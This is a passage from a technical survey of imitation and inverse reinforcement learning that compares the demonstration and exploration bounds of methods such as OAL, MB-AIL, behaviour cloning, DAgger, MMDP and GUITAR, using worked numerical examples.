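More recent active methods mostly try to save the expert's time instead of the learner's. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) assume that the learner knows the transition model and can choose where each demonstration starts. The expert makes mistakes, taking each action with a probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the total reward from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. A larger β means fewer mistakes.

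PAC-EIG, an algorithm by Bajgar and colleagues, starts with a probability distribution over rewards and updates it after each demonstration. For every state and action, it also tracks whether switching to that action would improve on the apprentice's current choice not at all, negligibly or significantly. It requests the demonstration expected to reveal most about these three possibilities. Once the apprentice knows to avoid an action, the algorithm doesn't request demonstrations just to find out exactly how bad that action is. Bajgar and colleagues prove a bound on the expected number of demonstrations, the first such guarantee for active learning from an expert who makes mistakes.

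They also show that an earlier method can fail because it requests demonstrations from places where the expert's actions are hardest to predict. Their test grid contains a jail that nobody can leave. All actions there are equally good, so the expert acts at random, and the earlier method can request demonstrations from the jail forever and learn nothing.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose among environments that share one unknown reward but have different transitions. This can be useful in a robotics lab, where changing an object's friction or weight is easy but every demonstration needs a skilled operator.

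Demonstrations in several environments can distinguish rewards that no number of demonstrations in one environment could. For example, when the hiker's climbs succeed with probability 0.8, adding 1 to the reward on the summit and subtracting 0.8 from the reward for climbing leaves the average total for climbing unchanged, so the expert behaves exactly as before. If the landslide lowers the probability to 0.5, the same two changes make climbing worth 0.3 less, so the expert's behaviour after the landslide can distinguish the original reward from the changed one.

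Villin and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that the expert randomises in a known way, choosing better actions more often. For each environment P, they calculate an information matrix I(P), which measures how much the expert's behaviour in P would change if the weights changed. Let J be the sum of these matrices over all the rounds so far. The information gain of an environment is

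gain(P) = max over v of (vᵀ I(P) v) / (vᵀ J v),

where v ranges over the directions in which the weights could be wrong and at least one environment could reveal it. The gain is large if P would reveal a lot about something that earlier demonstrations left uncertain. It also limits the apprentice's loss: in each environment, the loss is at most about the gain multiplied by a factor that is the same for all of them. The environment with the largest gain is thus the one where the learned reward might fail worst, and also the most informative place for the next demonstration.

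The learner can calculate the gains reliably only once it has a reasonable estimate of the weights. It therefore begins with a warm-up phase in which it goes through all the environments in turn, and only then starts choosing. After n rounds with m demonstrations each, the loss in every available environment is at most of order

d\* · d_U / (nm),

up to logarithms. Here d_U is the number of independent directions that the environments can reveal together, and d\* is a related measure of dimension that allows for noise in the demonstrations. Halving the loss takes only twice as many demonstrations instead of four times as many, because a small error in the weights causes a loss proportional to its square. The number of environments affects only the length of the warm-up. If the learner kept taking turns throughout, the analysis would give a bound with the number of environments in place of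 d_U. For an environment outside the available set, the bound has an extra term that more demonstrations cannot reduce, since the new environment may depend on parts of the reward that none of the others reveal.

Villin and colleagues let each method request 100 demonstrations from ten random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, then measured its worst loss over 1,000 new environments. Choosing which environments to learn from helps when most of them are redundant. When the ten training environments differed from each other to varying degrees, the loss was 0.136 for the two-phase method, 0.196 for taking turns between environments and 0.244 for learning in a single environment. When they were all about equally different, choosing hardly helped, and the loss was 0.029 for the two-phase method and 0.032 for taking turns.

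On a set of 100 mazes, the method without a warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to match what taking turns achieved with 100. It often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An expert who cannot reach a goal wanders evenly, which shows that the other places are all worth the same. Skipping the warm-up also gave the best result in the experiment with varied random environments, a loss of 0.126, but the guarantee covers only the version with the warm-up.

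Neither of these methods reduces the learner's own exploration. Bajgar and colleagues assume the transitions are known, and Villin and colleagues' method needs an optimal policy for every environment the learner might choose. Without simulators, a learner would have to explore each environment first, so a hundred mazes would take a hundred explorations. Reward-free exploration could provide the models, but neither method's guarantee allows for errors in them.

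## Is it cheaper to explore and imitate at the same time?

An interleaved learner updates its reward estimate, policy and exploration in one loop, rather than finishing its exploration before it imitates. At the fork, it keeps returning to the cliff path only while that path might still do well under its current reward estimate.

### A reward player and a policy player

Shani, Zahavy and Mannor (2021), in *Online Apprenticeship Learning*, treat imitation as a repeated game. One player chooses rewards that expose the apprentice's shortcomings, and the other improves the policy under those rewards. Their algorithm, OAL, works with costs, but the version with rewards is equivalent. In every episode, the learner does the following:

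1. Run the current policy for one episode and update the transition model P̂.
2. Compute Q(s, a), the value in P̂ of taking action a in state s and then following the current policy. Use the current reward plus a bonus of order H√(S/n), where n counts earlier visits.
3. Multiply the probability of each action by exp(t·Q), for a small step size t, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.
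4. Raise the reward wherever the expert's estimated visits exceed the policy's visits in P̂, lower it wherever they fall short, and keep it between 0 and 1.

Suppose the expert at the fork always takes the meadow path, while the apprentice still takes each path half the time. The expert reaches the carrot in 90% of episodes and the apprentice in 45%, so the carrot's reward goes up. The reward for the treasure, which only the apprentice reaches, goes down. The apprentice then takes the meadow path more often, and the reward changes less as the apprentice's visits approach the expert's.

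MB-TAIL's matching loop updates the reward in much the same way as OAL. On each pass, MB-TAIL solves a complete planning problem in a model it has finished learning, whereas OAL takes only a small step towards a better policy, using a new episode from the real environment.

### From regret to sample complexity

Regret is the total amount by which a series of choices falls short of the best single choice in hindsight. After K episodes with policies π₁, …, π_K and rewards r₁, …, r_K, each player has its own regret:

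- For the policy player, no single policy would have earned more than R_π above what the learner earned under the same rewards.
- For the reward player, no single reward would have shown a total gap between the expert's estimated value and the learner's values more than R_r larger than the one the chosen rewards showed.

Let e be the largest error, over all rewards, in the estimate of the expert's value. For any reward r, the total shortfall of the K policies is then at most

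Σ [V(πᴱ, r) − V(πₖ, r)] ≤ Σ [V(πᴱ, rₖ) − V(πₖ, rₖ)] + R_r + 2Ke ≤ R_π + R_r + 2Ke.

The first inequality replaces r with the rewards the player chose. It uses the estimate of the expert's value twice, which adds 2Ke. The second inequality holds because the expert's policy is one of the policies the learner competes with.

Shani and colleagues prove that both regrets are at most of order √(H⁴S²AK). If the learner finally picks one of its K policies at random, its expected shortfall is the average over all K, or about √(H⁴S²A/K) + 2e. The first term falls below ε once K is of order

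H⁴S²A / ε².

The number of demonstrations depends only on e. Shani and colleagues prove that e is at most about √(H³SA/N) with N demonstrations, so getting e down to ε takes about H³SA/ε² demonstrations. Xu and colleagues list a smaller number for OAL, H²S/ε², which is how many plain counting needs when the expert is deterministic.

With 20 states, 5 actions, 20 steps and ε = 0.1, these bounds are 800,000 demonstrations and 32 billion episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. For the two-stage method MB-TAIL, they are 18,000 demonstrations and 1.6 billion episodes. The difference in demonstrations comes from how each method estimates the expert's visits, not from interleaving. The proof works for any such estimate, so OAL could use MB-TAIL's, which takes far fewer demonstrations and some extra episodes to run the clone.

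That leaves a factor of H in the number of episodes. OAL's analysis lacks the variance argument that saves RF-Express this factor.

The comparison omits an advantage of OAL's guarantee. Regret counts every episode, so the apprentice's average performance must approach the expert's while it is still learning. A two-stage learner can perform terribly throughout its exploration, and for a car on a public road, that may matter more than a factor of H.

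Shani and colleagues also tested whether OAL needs its exploration bonus. In their 32-step test, one action usually keeps the learner in a good state, and the other sends it to a bad state for the rest of the episode. The expert always chooses the first. OAL had lower regret with the bonus than without it, however many demonstrations it received. When the first action rarely failed, a learner without the bonus did almost as well if it used the demonstrations to initialise its transition model.

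### Does the loop need S²?

OAL has the same S² factor as reward-free exploration, although it imitates only one expert. If this factor came only from preparing for every reward, a method that explores and imitates at the same time should be able to avoid it.

Some of it comes from the unknown transitions rather than the game itself. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar loop in which the learner can compute each policy's value exactly. Its bound for the version that starts from scratch is about (H²SA + H⁴)/ε² rounds, which in the example is 20 million instead of 32 billion.

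In OAL, not knowing the transitions adds to the regret bounds of both players. The reward player uses P̂ to calculate how often the current policy visits each state, and the proof bounds the error by adding up the errors in all S next-state probabilities. The reward player can avoid this error by instead counting the visits in the episode the learner has just run. A single episode gives a very noisy count, but the noise largely cancels over K episodes, and a standard calculation then gives a regret of about H√(SAK), without the extra S.

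The policy player's share is harder to remove. Its bonus contains √S because each new reward may depend on the data collected so far, which is also why reward-free exploration needs the extra S. The rewards in OAL are not arbitrary, since they change slowly and respond to a single expert, but the proof doesn't use this.

The known lower bounds do not answer the question either, because they apply to planning for every reward or scoring every reward, not to imitation. The 2025 paper that introduced the next algorithm includes a table of known results, which still lists MB-TAIL's S² as the interaction bound for tabular problems.

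### MB-AIL: optimism about the model

Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, propose an interleaved method that also learns a transition model but has no explicit bonus. The learner starts with a class of candidate models and a class of candidate rewards. In each episode, their algorithm, MB-AIL, does the following:

1. Run the current policy and add the episode to the data.
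2. Compare the total reward along this episode with the average total along the demonstrations, for every candidate reward. Choose the next reward with an algorithm that has low regret on these comparisons.
3. Keep every candidate model that explains the recorded transitions almost as well as the best one. The log-likelihood may be lower by at most β, which is of order log(K|𝒫|/δ), where |𝒫| is the number of candidate models.
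4. Among all policies and all remaining models, choose the pair with the highest predicted value under the current reward. Use that policy in the next episode.

After K episodes, the learner picks one of its policies at random. Step 4 makes the learner explore. If a walker has tried the cliff path only twice, some remaining model still predicts that the path nearly always succeeds. When the current reward makes success valuable, the walker tries the path again, and the new data rule out the most optimistic models.

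The bounds depend on how much the total reward varies from one episode to the next. Let v be the largest variance of the total reward for any policy the planner can choose and any candidate reward, and let vᴱ be the largest such variance for the expert. Li and colleagues scale rewards so that the total is at most 1. With rewards of up to 1 per step, as in the bounds for OAL and MB-TAIL, their ε becomes ε/H, and MB-AIL needs about

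vᴱ · log|ℛ| / ε² + H · log|ℛ| / ε

demonstrations and

(v · (d_E · log|𝒫| + log|ℛ|) + H²) / ε² + H · (d_E · log|𝒫| + log|ℛ|) / ε

episodes. Here |ℛ| is the number of candidate rewards, and d_E is the eluder dimension of the model class. For infinite classes, covering and bracketing numbers, which count how many functions are enough to approximate the whole class, replace |ℛ| and |𝒫|.

The variance v is at most H²/4. If v is close to zero, most of the 1/ε² terms disappear, and halving ε only doubles the number of demonstrations. The number of episodes still has an H²/ε² term because the reward player's average regret shrinks only as 1/√K.

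If the expert and the environment are both deterministic, though, the apprentice doesn't need to explore at all. Episodes in this analysis start from a fixed state, so every demonstration is identical and the apprentice can copy a single one. The bound is more informative when the environment is slightly random, so that the apprentice sometimes leaves the demonstrated path but the total reward still varies little.

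### What MB-AIL's bound gives in a table

Substituting a table into the general bound makes it comparable with MB-TAIL's. Li and colleagues assume that transitions stay the same at every step. To allow them to change, one can treat the same state at different steps as different states. The model then has HSA rows of S probabilities each, so log|𝒫| is about HS²A, while d_E and log|ℛ| are both about HSA. The main term for the episodes becomes

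v · H²S³A² / ε².

This is vSA/H times MB-TAIL's bound. In the example, it is smaller only if v is below 0.2, so the standard deviation of the total reward, which can be as high as 20, must be below about 0.45 for every policy and reward. Even then, the 1/ε term alone is 16 billion episodes, ten times MB-TAIL's total. The general bound is therefore smaller than MB-TAIL's only when v is below about H/(SA) and ε is below about 1/(SA).

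Most of this excess comes from applying a general analysis to the tabular case. The allowance β covers the errors in all HSA rows together, but the eluder argument applies the full allowance to each row separately. In a table, each row has its own data and needs an allowance of only about S. Adding these up gives HS²A instead of d_E · log|𝒫|, which suggests that a proof specific to the tabular case could achieve about v · HS²A/ε² episodes. With v of order H², this matches MB-TAIL's rate. With a smaller variance, interleaving would need proportionally fewer episodes, but the S² factor would remain.

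MB-AIL's demonstration bound is also weaker for a deterministic expert in a random environment, which is the case MB-TAIL handles best. MB-AIL averages total rewards over the demonstrations, and these totals vary with the environment's randomness even if the expert always takes the same action in a given state at a given step. In the example, MB-AIL's bound is 200,000 · vᴱ + 400,000 demonstrations, compared with 18,000 for MB-TAIL.

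### How much interaction is unavoidable?

Any valid lower bound on interaction must shrink as the number of demonstrations grows. If the expert is deterministic, an apprentice with about H²S/ε demonstrations can copy the actions it has seen without interacting with the environment.

Li and colleagues prove one that does. In their hard problem, the learner starts in a random state and takes an action with two parts. A hidden pattern in the environment determines which first parts are most likely to avoid a failure state. A second hidden pattern, in the reward, determines which second part is best. After that first step, the learner stays where it is. The expert's actions depend on both patterns, so each demonstration also reveals something about the transitions. Up to constants and further terms, a learner with N demonstrations needs

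N ≥ v / ε² and K ≥ v · log²|𝒫| · e⁻ᴺ / ε².

With no demonstrations, the second bound resembles MB-AIL's upper bound when d_E is about as large as log|𝒫|. Li and colleagues conclude that MB-AIL uses interaction optimally, up to logarithmic factors, when demonstrations are limited.

However, "limited" has to mean very few demonstrations here. Suppose v/ε² is 4,000 and there are 2⁴⁰ candidate models. Without demonstrations, the bound on interaction is about 3 million episodes, ignoring constants. With 10 demonstrations it is about 140, and with 15 it is below one. Yet under the first bound, the learner needs on the order of 4,000 demonstrations to succeed at all. Unless v/ε² is very small, the interaction bound falls below one episode long before the learner has enough demonstrations to reach error ε. The theorem therefore leaves open how many episodes a learner with enough demonstrations must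 run.

### Linear models and general function classes

Interleaving has a clearer theoretical advantage in problems with too many states for a table. RFLin, the reward-free explorer for linear models, has too weak a guarantee for the two-stage proof, but an interleaved learner doesn't need as strong a guarantee. It runs each policy it considers, so it can measure the policy's visits directly, and it only has to be optimistic about the current reward.

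*Imitation Learning in Discounted Linear MDPs without exploration assumptions* (Viano, Skoulakis and Cevher, 2024) studies the linear model with d features. Its algorithm, BRIG, evaluates policies by linear regression. When converted to episodes of H steps, BRIG's bounds are H²d/ε² demonstrations and H⁴d³/ε² episodes. With 10 features, 20 steps and ε = 0.1, that is 400,000 demonstrations and 16 billion episodes, while RFLin's full bound is about 20 trillion episodes.

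Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning for Online and Offline Setting*, analyse an optimistic interleaved method called OGAP. It applies to linear mixture models, in which the transition model is a weighted sum of known components and the learner has to find the weights. Their regret bound is of order

H²√(d³K) + KH^(3/2)d/√N.

Dividing by K, as for OAL, gives H³d²/ε² demonstrations and H⁴d³/ε² episodes. For the same kind of model, with transitions that stay the same at every step, MB-AIL's main term is v · d²/ε² episodes. Since v is at most H²/4, that term is smaller than H⁴d³/ε² by a factor of at least about H²d.

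Neural networks do not fit either linear model. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Provably and Practically Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning with General Function Approximation*, therefore let the learner choose from arbitrary classes of rewards and value functions. In their algorithm, OPT-AIL, the reward player compares each new episode with the demonstrations, as in MB-AIL. But OPT-AIL learns no transition model. For the current reward, it looks for a value function Q that minimises

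(Bellman error of Q) − λ · (best value of Q at the start).

The Bellman error measures how far Q's value at the current step is from the reward plus its best value at the next step. The second part favours optimistic value functions among those that fit the data about equally well, so the policy that follows Q explores. The learner needs no visit counts or feature covariances, which are hard to maintain for a neural network.

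The guarantee assumes that the reward class contains the true reward and that the value function class contains the optimal value function for every candidate reward. It also assumes that applying one step of backward planning to any function in the value function class gives another function in that class. A small network may not meet any of these assumptions.

All bounds in the table are for rewards of up to 1 per step and omit constants, logarithms in ε and δ, and terms that matter less as ε shrinks. The dimension d_G is related to the eluder dimension, and |𝒬| measures the size of the class of value functions.

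| Method | Setting | Demonstrations | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MB-TAIL (two-stage) | Table, deterministic expert | H^(3/2)S/ε | H³S²A/ε² |
| OAL | Table, deterministic expert | H²S/ε² | H⁴S²A/ε² |
| MB-AIL | Table | vᴱHSA/ε² | vH²S³A²/ε² |
| BRIG | Linear model | H²d/ε² | H⁴d³/ε² |
| OGAP | Linear mixture | H³d²/ε² | H⁴d³/ε² |
| MB-AIL | Linear mixture, same transitions at every step | vᴱd/ε² | vd²/ε² |
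| OPT-AIL | General classes | H² log\|ℛ\|/ε² | H⁴d_G log(\|𝒬\|\|ℛ\|)/ε² |
| MB-AIL | General classes, same transitions at every step | vᴱ log\|ℛ\|/ε² | v(d_E log\|𝒫\| + log\|ℛ\|)/ε² |

The last two rows measure complexity differently, so neither bound is always smaller. MB-AIL has the better dependence on H, but its model class must contain the true transition model. A robot's camera images may be much harder to predict than the values the robot needs to choose its actions.

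### MB-AIL in experiments

Li and colleagues tested a neural-network version of MB-AIL on three simulated robots, with 64 expert trajectories per task and three random seeds. They compared it with behavioural cloning, OPT-AIL and GAIL. GAIL is a widely used method that trains a network to tell the apprentice's behaviour from the expert's and rewards the apprentice for behaviour that the network classifies as the expert's. The table shows average total rewards, followed by the approximate number of single steps that OPT-AIL and MB-AIL needed to reach their best performance.

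| Task | Expert | Cloning | GAIL | OPT-AIL | MB-AIL | Steps, OPT-AIL | Steps, MB-AIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,609 | 2,857 | 3,212 | 3,439 | 3,451 | 210,000 | 60,000 |
| Walker2d | 4,637 | 2,697 | 3,777 | 4,238 | 4,170 | 320,000 | 120,000 |
| Humanoid | 5,885 | 343 | 1,614 | 2,014 | 5,816 | 220,000 | 90,000 |

MB-AIL needed less than half as many steps as OPT-AIL on every task. On Humanoid, its lead was larger than the step counts show, because OPT-AIL never came close to the expert's performance. These results support learning a transition model, but they provide little evidence about when to explore, because GAIL and OPT-AIL, like MB-AIL, alternate between updating the reward and the policy, and none of the methods explored first and imitated afterwards.

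Imitation through rewards might need fewer demonstrations than cloning because MB-AIL's demonstration bound depends on the size of the reward class, while cloning's depends on the size of the policy class. In a further test of this explanation on Walker2d, halving the width of the reward network barely changed the result, from 4,170 to 4,110, but cutting the policy network from 1,024 to 256 units per layer reduced it to 705. A simple reward was therefore enough to teach a policy that needed a large network.

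### Giving the loop a head start

An interleaved learner can use fewer episodes by starting from a clone of the expert. This often helps less than hoped because the clone gets worse in the first rounds of training. Xu, Chen and colleagues trace the problem to the initial reward. If it is random, the learner immediately starts changing a reasonable policy to fit a meaningless reward.

Their algorithm, CoPT-AIL, takes both starting points from the same clone. The initial reward for an action is the logarithm of the probability with which the clone takes it. To see why this is sensible, suppose that the expert randomises, choosing each action with probability proportional to exp(Q). If V is the corresponding value function, then

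log πᴱₕ(a | s) = rₕ(s, a) − Vₕ(s) + Σ Pₕ(s′ | s, a) · Vₕ₊₁(s′).

Over an episode, the V terms cancel on average except for the one at the start, which is the same for every policy. Using the logarithm as the reward therefore gives the same differences in value between policies as using the true reward, even though the two rewards may look different.

On eight simulated control tasks, Xu and colleagues found that starting from a cloned policy alone was about as slow as starting from scratch. Starting from both the policy and the reward made learning faster and more stable.

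The theory behind the head start covers less than the experiments do. It assumes that the learner can compute policy values exactly, so the bound leaves out the interaction needed to explore. The bound also contains a factor C, the largest ratio, over all states, of how often the clone visits a state to how often the expert does. If an expert driver ends up in a ditch once in 10,000 episodes and the clone does so in half of them, C is at least 5,000. The guarantee is therefore weakest when the clone makes the mistakes that further interaction is supposed to correct.

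## Can expert demonstrations replace exploration?

Behavioural cloning is the simplest way to learn from an expert, and it involves no exploration. The learner uses supervised learning to fit a policy to the state-action pairs in the demonstrations. In the tabular setting with a deterministic expert, this produces the same kind of cloned policy that MB-TAIL runs.

With m demonstrations, such a clone meets an uncovered state in at most a fraction SH/m of its episodes on average, by the same calculation as for MIMIC-MD, and each of these episodes loses at most H. The clone therefore falls short of the expert by at most about H²S/m, so

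H²S / ε

expert trajectories are enough. With 20 states, 20 steps and ε = 0.1, that is 80,000 trajectories. MB-TAIL needs only about 18,000, but it also needs 1.6 billion episodes of exploration. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that no method that learns from demonstrations alone can improve on cloning's rate in the worst case.

### When small mistakes become large ones

Suppose a car earns a reward of 1 for every second it stays on the road, an episode lasts 1,000 seconds, and a cloned driver makes a mistake in one second out of 10,000. The clone loses an average of about 48 per episode if a mistake puts the car in a ditch for the rest of the episode, but only 0.1 if the car just wobbles for a second. In the ditch case, doubling the episode length H roughly doubles both the chance of a mistake and the time lost to it, so the loss grows as H². This error compounding was long the standard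 explanation for why cloning needs so many demonstrations.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the explanation is incomplete. One factor of H in the bound H²S/ε is the reward that a failed episode can lose. The other arises because the expert may follow a different rule at each step, so the clone has to learn what the expert does in each of S states at each of H steps. If the expert acts the same way in a state at every step, the clone can use one observation of that state for all H steps, and the bound falls to about HS/ε.

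A short calculation shows why, when every candidate policy is deterministic. Suppose a candidate disagrees with the expert somewhere in a fraction p of the expert's episodes. The chance that n demonstrations never expose it is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e⁻ᵖⁿ. If there are |Π| candidates, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate that fits all the demonstrations has

p ≤ log(|Π|/δ) / n.

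The clone and the expert act identically until they first disagree, so p is also the probability that the clone departs from the expert when it acts on its own. The clone loses at most R, the largest possible total reward, in each such episode, so its shortfall is at most R · log(|Π|/δ)/n. The older analysis bounded the average error per step and then multiplied by H to cover all the steps, which made the result H times larger.

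Foster and colleagues extend this to candidate policies that randomise. Their learner chooses the policy that gives the expert's recorded actions the highest probability, which is how most practitioners already do behaviour cloning. If the expert is deterministic, the chosen policy's shortfall is at most 8R · log(2|Π|/δ)/n. In the tabular setting, log |Π| is S · log A for policies that ignore the time step and HS · log A for policies that depend on it.

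In the example with 20 states and 20 steps, cloning needs about 4,000 trajectories instead of 80,000 if the expert is step-independent, ignoring constants and logarithms. This is fewer than MB-TAIL's 18,000, although the analysis of MB-TAIL doesn't make use of step-independence. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues scaled the rewards so that longer episodes were not worth more, and the clone's shortfall did not grow with episode length.

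An expert who randomises is harder to copy. Foster and colleagues' bound is then about σ² · log |Π|/ε² demonstrations, where σ² measures how much the expert's random choices affect its own total reward. The value of σ² is zero for a deterministic expert but can be as large as H², and Foster and colleagues prove that the dependence on σ² is unavoidable.

Rajaraman and colleagues had also proved a rate of H²S/m for experts that randomise, up to a logarithmic factor, but their bound concerns the average over all datasets the learner might receive. If an expert chooses a good action half the time, one dataset might produce a clone that chooses it 48% of the time, and another a clone that chooses it 52% of the time. These errors cancel in the average, but a learner with only one dataset gets a clone that still has its error.

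### Does it help to ask the expert about the clone's own mistakes?

DAgger (Ross et al., 2011) lets the apprentice act, then asks the expert what it would have done in the states the apprentice reached. The apprentice adds the answers to its data and trains again. For example, an apprentice driver that drifts towards the kerb learns how to steer back, which a perfect demonstration never shows.

Whether this saves anything depends on how much reward a mistake loses. Let μ be the most that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. It may be about 1 if the mistake causes only a wobble, and is close to H if it ends in a ditch. With a separate rule for every step, the version of DAgger that Foster and colleagues analyse needs about μHS/ε episodes with expert answers. In the example, that is 4,000 if μ = 1 and 80,000 if μ = 20. In the worst case of Rajaraman and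 colleagues, where queries do not help, mistakes lose as much reward as possible.

If the expert follows the same rule at every step, queries to the expert can improve little on cloning, even when each mistake loses little reward. Foster and colleagues construct a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which μ is 1, and prove that every method falls short of the expert by at least order H/n after n episodes, with or without queries. Cloning already achieves this dependence on H.

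### Running the policy that looks best

Cloning learns nothing about the environment. A learner that also builds a transition model from the demonstrations can plan, but the model will be poor wherever the expert never went. Abbeel and Ng (2005), in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the learner can correct such a model without deliberately exploring. Unlike in their work of 2004, they assume that the learner knows the reward. Their algorithm is a loop:

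1. Record the teacher's demonstrations and estimate the teacher's average total reward.
2. Fit a transition model to all the trajectories collected so far.
3. Compute a nearly optimal policy in this model and test it in the real environment.
4. Stop if it does about as well as the teacher. Otherwise, add the test episodes to the data and return to step 2.

Suppose the teacher at the fork always takes the meadow path, which earns 0.55 on average. The demonstrations contain nothing about the cliff path, and the learner initially guesses that it leads to the treasure 80% of the time. The model predicts 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9 for the cliff path, so the learner tries it and earns only 0.2. The failed test provides the missing data, which show that the cliff path leads to the treasure about one time in ten, and the learner takes the meadow path from then on.

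Every failure must be informative in this way. With enough demonstrations, the model predicts the teacher's value to within ε/8. The learner's policy is within ε/8 of the best in the model, so its predicted value is at most ε/4 below the teacher's true value. A policy fails the test only if its measured value is more than ε/2 below the teacher's, and measurement errors account for at most ε/8 of that gap. Its true value is therefore at least 3ε/8 below the teacher's, so the model overestimated it by at least ε/8.

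An error of this size must come from states and actions that the policy visits. Abbeel and Ng show that, with rewards between 0 and 1, the policy must visit a state and action with a transition error above ε/(16H²) in at least one episode out of 16H/ε. Testing the policy therefore adds data about these states and actions. Since the learner needs only a limited number of visits to estimate the transitions for each state and action accurately, it can fail only a limited number of times.

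If transitions are the same at every step, and ignoring constants and logarithms, Abbeel and Ng's proven guarantee requires H⁵S³A/ε³ demonstrations and up to the same number of rounds, with H²/ε² test episodes in each. In the example with 5 actions, that is about 130 trillion demonstrations and up to about 5 quintillion test episodes. These figures overstate how many samples are needed, because the analysis uses a factor of S² where the RF-UCRL analysis needs only S, and it counts just one episode from each test as data. Even so, the guarantee does not establish that the method needs fewer samples than cloning.

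Abbeel and Ng wanted a safer way to collect the data. They report that their autonomous helicopter first crashed during exploration by a human pilot, who moved the control sticks through their extreme ranges until the rotor head broke apart. None of the dozens of policies they had computed to fly well did anything similar.

The theorem does not guarantee such safety. A policy that looks best in a faulty model may lead the learner into the region where the model is wrong, as happened to the walker on the cliff path. The learner also stops as soon as it matches the teacher, so its model may still be wrong about everything it had no reason to try. If the walker had guessed at first that the cliff path works 5% of the time, it would never have tried that path. Its model would have been good enough for the known reward, but of little use for judging other rewards.

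### Starting where the expert has been

When the reward is unknown, the usual game between a reward player and a policy player brings back the search problem, because the policy player has to find behaviour that scores well under the current reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* uses a tree to show how hard this search can be. The learner chooses one of A branches at every step, and a candidate reward is 1 at a single leaf. The expert always takes the leftmost branch. With two branches and 20 steps, the tree has about a million leaves, and a learner that starts at the root may have to try most of them to find the reward.

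The paper's remedy is to start the learner in states from the demonstrations. One of its algorithms, MMDP (moment matching by dynamic programming), works backwards:

1. Place the learner in states that the expert reached at the last step, and find the policy for that step that compares best with the expert under the worst candidate reward.
2. Move back one step. Place the learner in states that the expert reached there, try random actions, and follow the policies already chosen for the remaining steps.
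3. Choose the policy for this step in the same way, and continue until the first step.

For each candidate reward, the learner only needs a policy that does as well as the expert, even if a better one exists. In the tree, if the reward is at the expert's leaf, the learner only has to try two branches at each of 20 steps, or 40 trials in all. If the reward is at some other leaf, the expert earns nothing, so the learner doesn't need to find it.

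The saving is exponential compared with standard inverse reinforcement learning, but not compared with imitation in general. The tree has no randomness, so a clone could copy the expert perfectly after one demonstration, without any interaction. Resets are more useful when the apprentice cannot avoid some mistakes. Suppose a ridge has three parallel tracks and only the upper two give a reward. The expert always stays on the middle track, but the apprentice's step-2 policy sometimes slips down a track and cannot get back up. A clone copies the expert at step 1 and occasionally ends up on the bottom track. MMDP's learner plays each episode to the end, so it finds that moving to the top track at step 1 makes the later slip harmless.

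The bound on the number of episodes MMDP needs depends on the number of states only through the logarithms of the sizes of the policy and reward classes, so it is useful for enormous trees. MMDP takes about H⁷A²/ε² episodes, times those logarithms, to reach a final shortfall of ε. For the small table in the running example, that is at least 3 trillion episodes, so a learner would do better to explore first.

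Restarting from the expert's states also has a drawback at test time, when the apprentice no longer gets those restarts. A single early mistake can take it to states where it never trained, and in the worst case its shortfall again grows as H² times its average training error. The paper therefore proposes FILTER, which starts some practice episodes from the expert's states and the rest from the usual starting state. With 25 demonstrations per task, FILTER learned faster than the standard game on four of five simulated control tasks. Using only expert states worked best in mazes, where the main difficulty is finding the way, and an even mixture worked better for walking robots.

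All of this assumes that someone can put the learner into any state the expert visited. This is weaker than assuming a full generative model, since the learner doesn't need access to states outside the demonstrations. Most simulators allow it, but nobody can place a real helicopter in mid-air at a chosen speed and angle.

### When the apprentice cannot do what the expert does

The guarantees so far assume that the apprentice can carry out the expert's policy. But a humanoid robot may be too weak to jump like the basketball player it imitates, and a driverless car may fail to recognise a police officer's hand signals. *Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Compounding Errors* (Espinosa Dice, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) reports that, without further assumptions, no efficient method of inverse reinforcement learning finds a policy that competes with the expert on every problem.

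*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) bases this on a theorem of Jia and colleagues. The theorem concerns a problem with two actions and about 2ᴴ states, where the learner has a class of up to 2ᴴ policies that excludes the expert's. To get within 1/4 of optimal, the learner needs a number of expert queries or simulator calls proportional to the number of policies in the class. This holds even if the expert answers each query with the exact value of an action and the learner can run the simulator from any state. Access to good starting states therefore cannot solve the problem by itself.

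Espinosa-Dice and colleagues also describe STILE, which compares every pair of policies in the class and selects the policy whose state visits best match the expert's. The number of demonstrations it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies, so a shortage of demonstrations is not the obstacle. However, a class of a million policies has about 500 billion pairs, and the method also requires knowing how often each policy visits every state. In tabular problems, reward-free exploration could estimate these frequencies, but it would not reduce the number of comparisons.

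The condition that rescues the efficient methods is called reward-agnostic policy completeness. Let G(s, a) be what the apprentice gains by taking action a once in state s and then continuing with its current policy π, compared with following π throughout. The completeness error for π and a reward r is

(average over s of max over a of G(s, a)) − (max over π′ of average over s of G(s, π′)),

where s ranges over the states the expert visits and π′ over the policies the apprentice can carry out. The difference is what the apprentice loses because its own policies can't make the best choice in every state. The reward-agnostic error κ is the largest such value over all policies π in the class and all candidate rewards.

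Suppose a police officer directs traffic in 2% of the seconds of an expert's drive, waving cars on half the time and stopping them the other half. A car that can't distinguish the two signals responds wrongly half the time, whatever it does, and each wrong response lowers the reward by 2. The completeness error for this reward is 0.02 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.02. In a 100-second drive, the car on average meets two signals, gets one wrong and loses 2, which is H = 100 times the completeness error.

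Espinosa-Dice and colleagues prove that this relationship holds in general. Their algorithm, GUITAR, practises from the expert's states as MMDP does, but chooses a new reward only after completing a whole policy. With unlimited demonstrations, its shortfall is at most

Hκ + H²ξ + H√(log|ℛ|/n),

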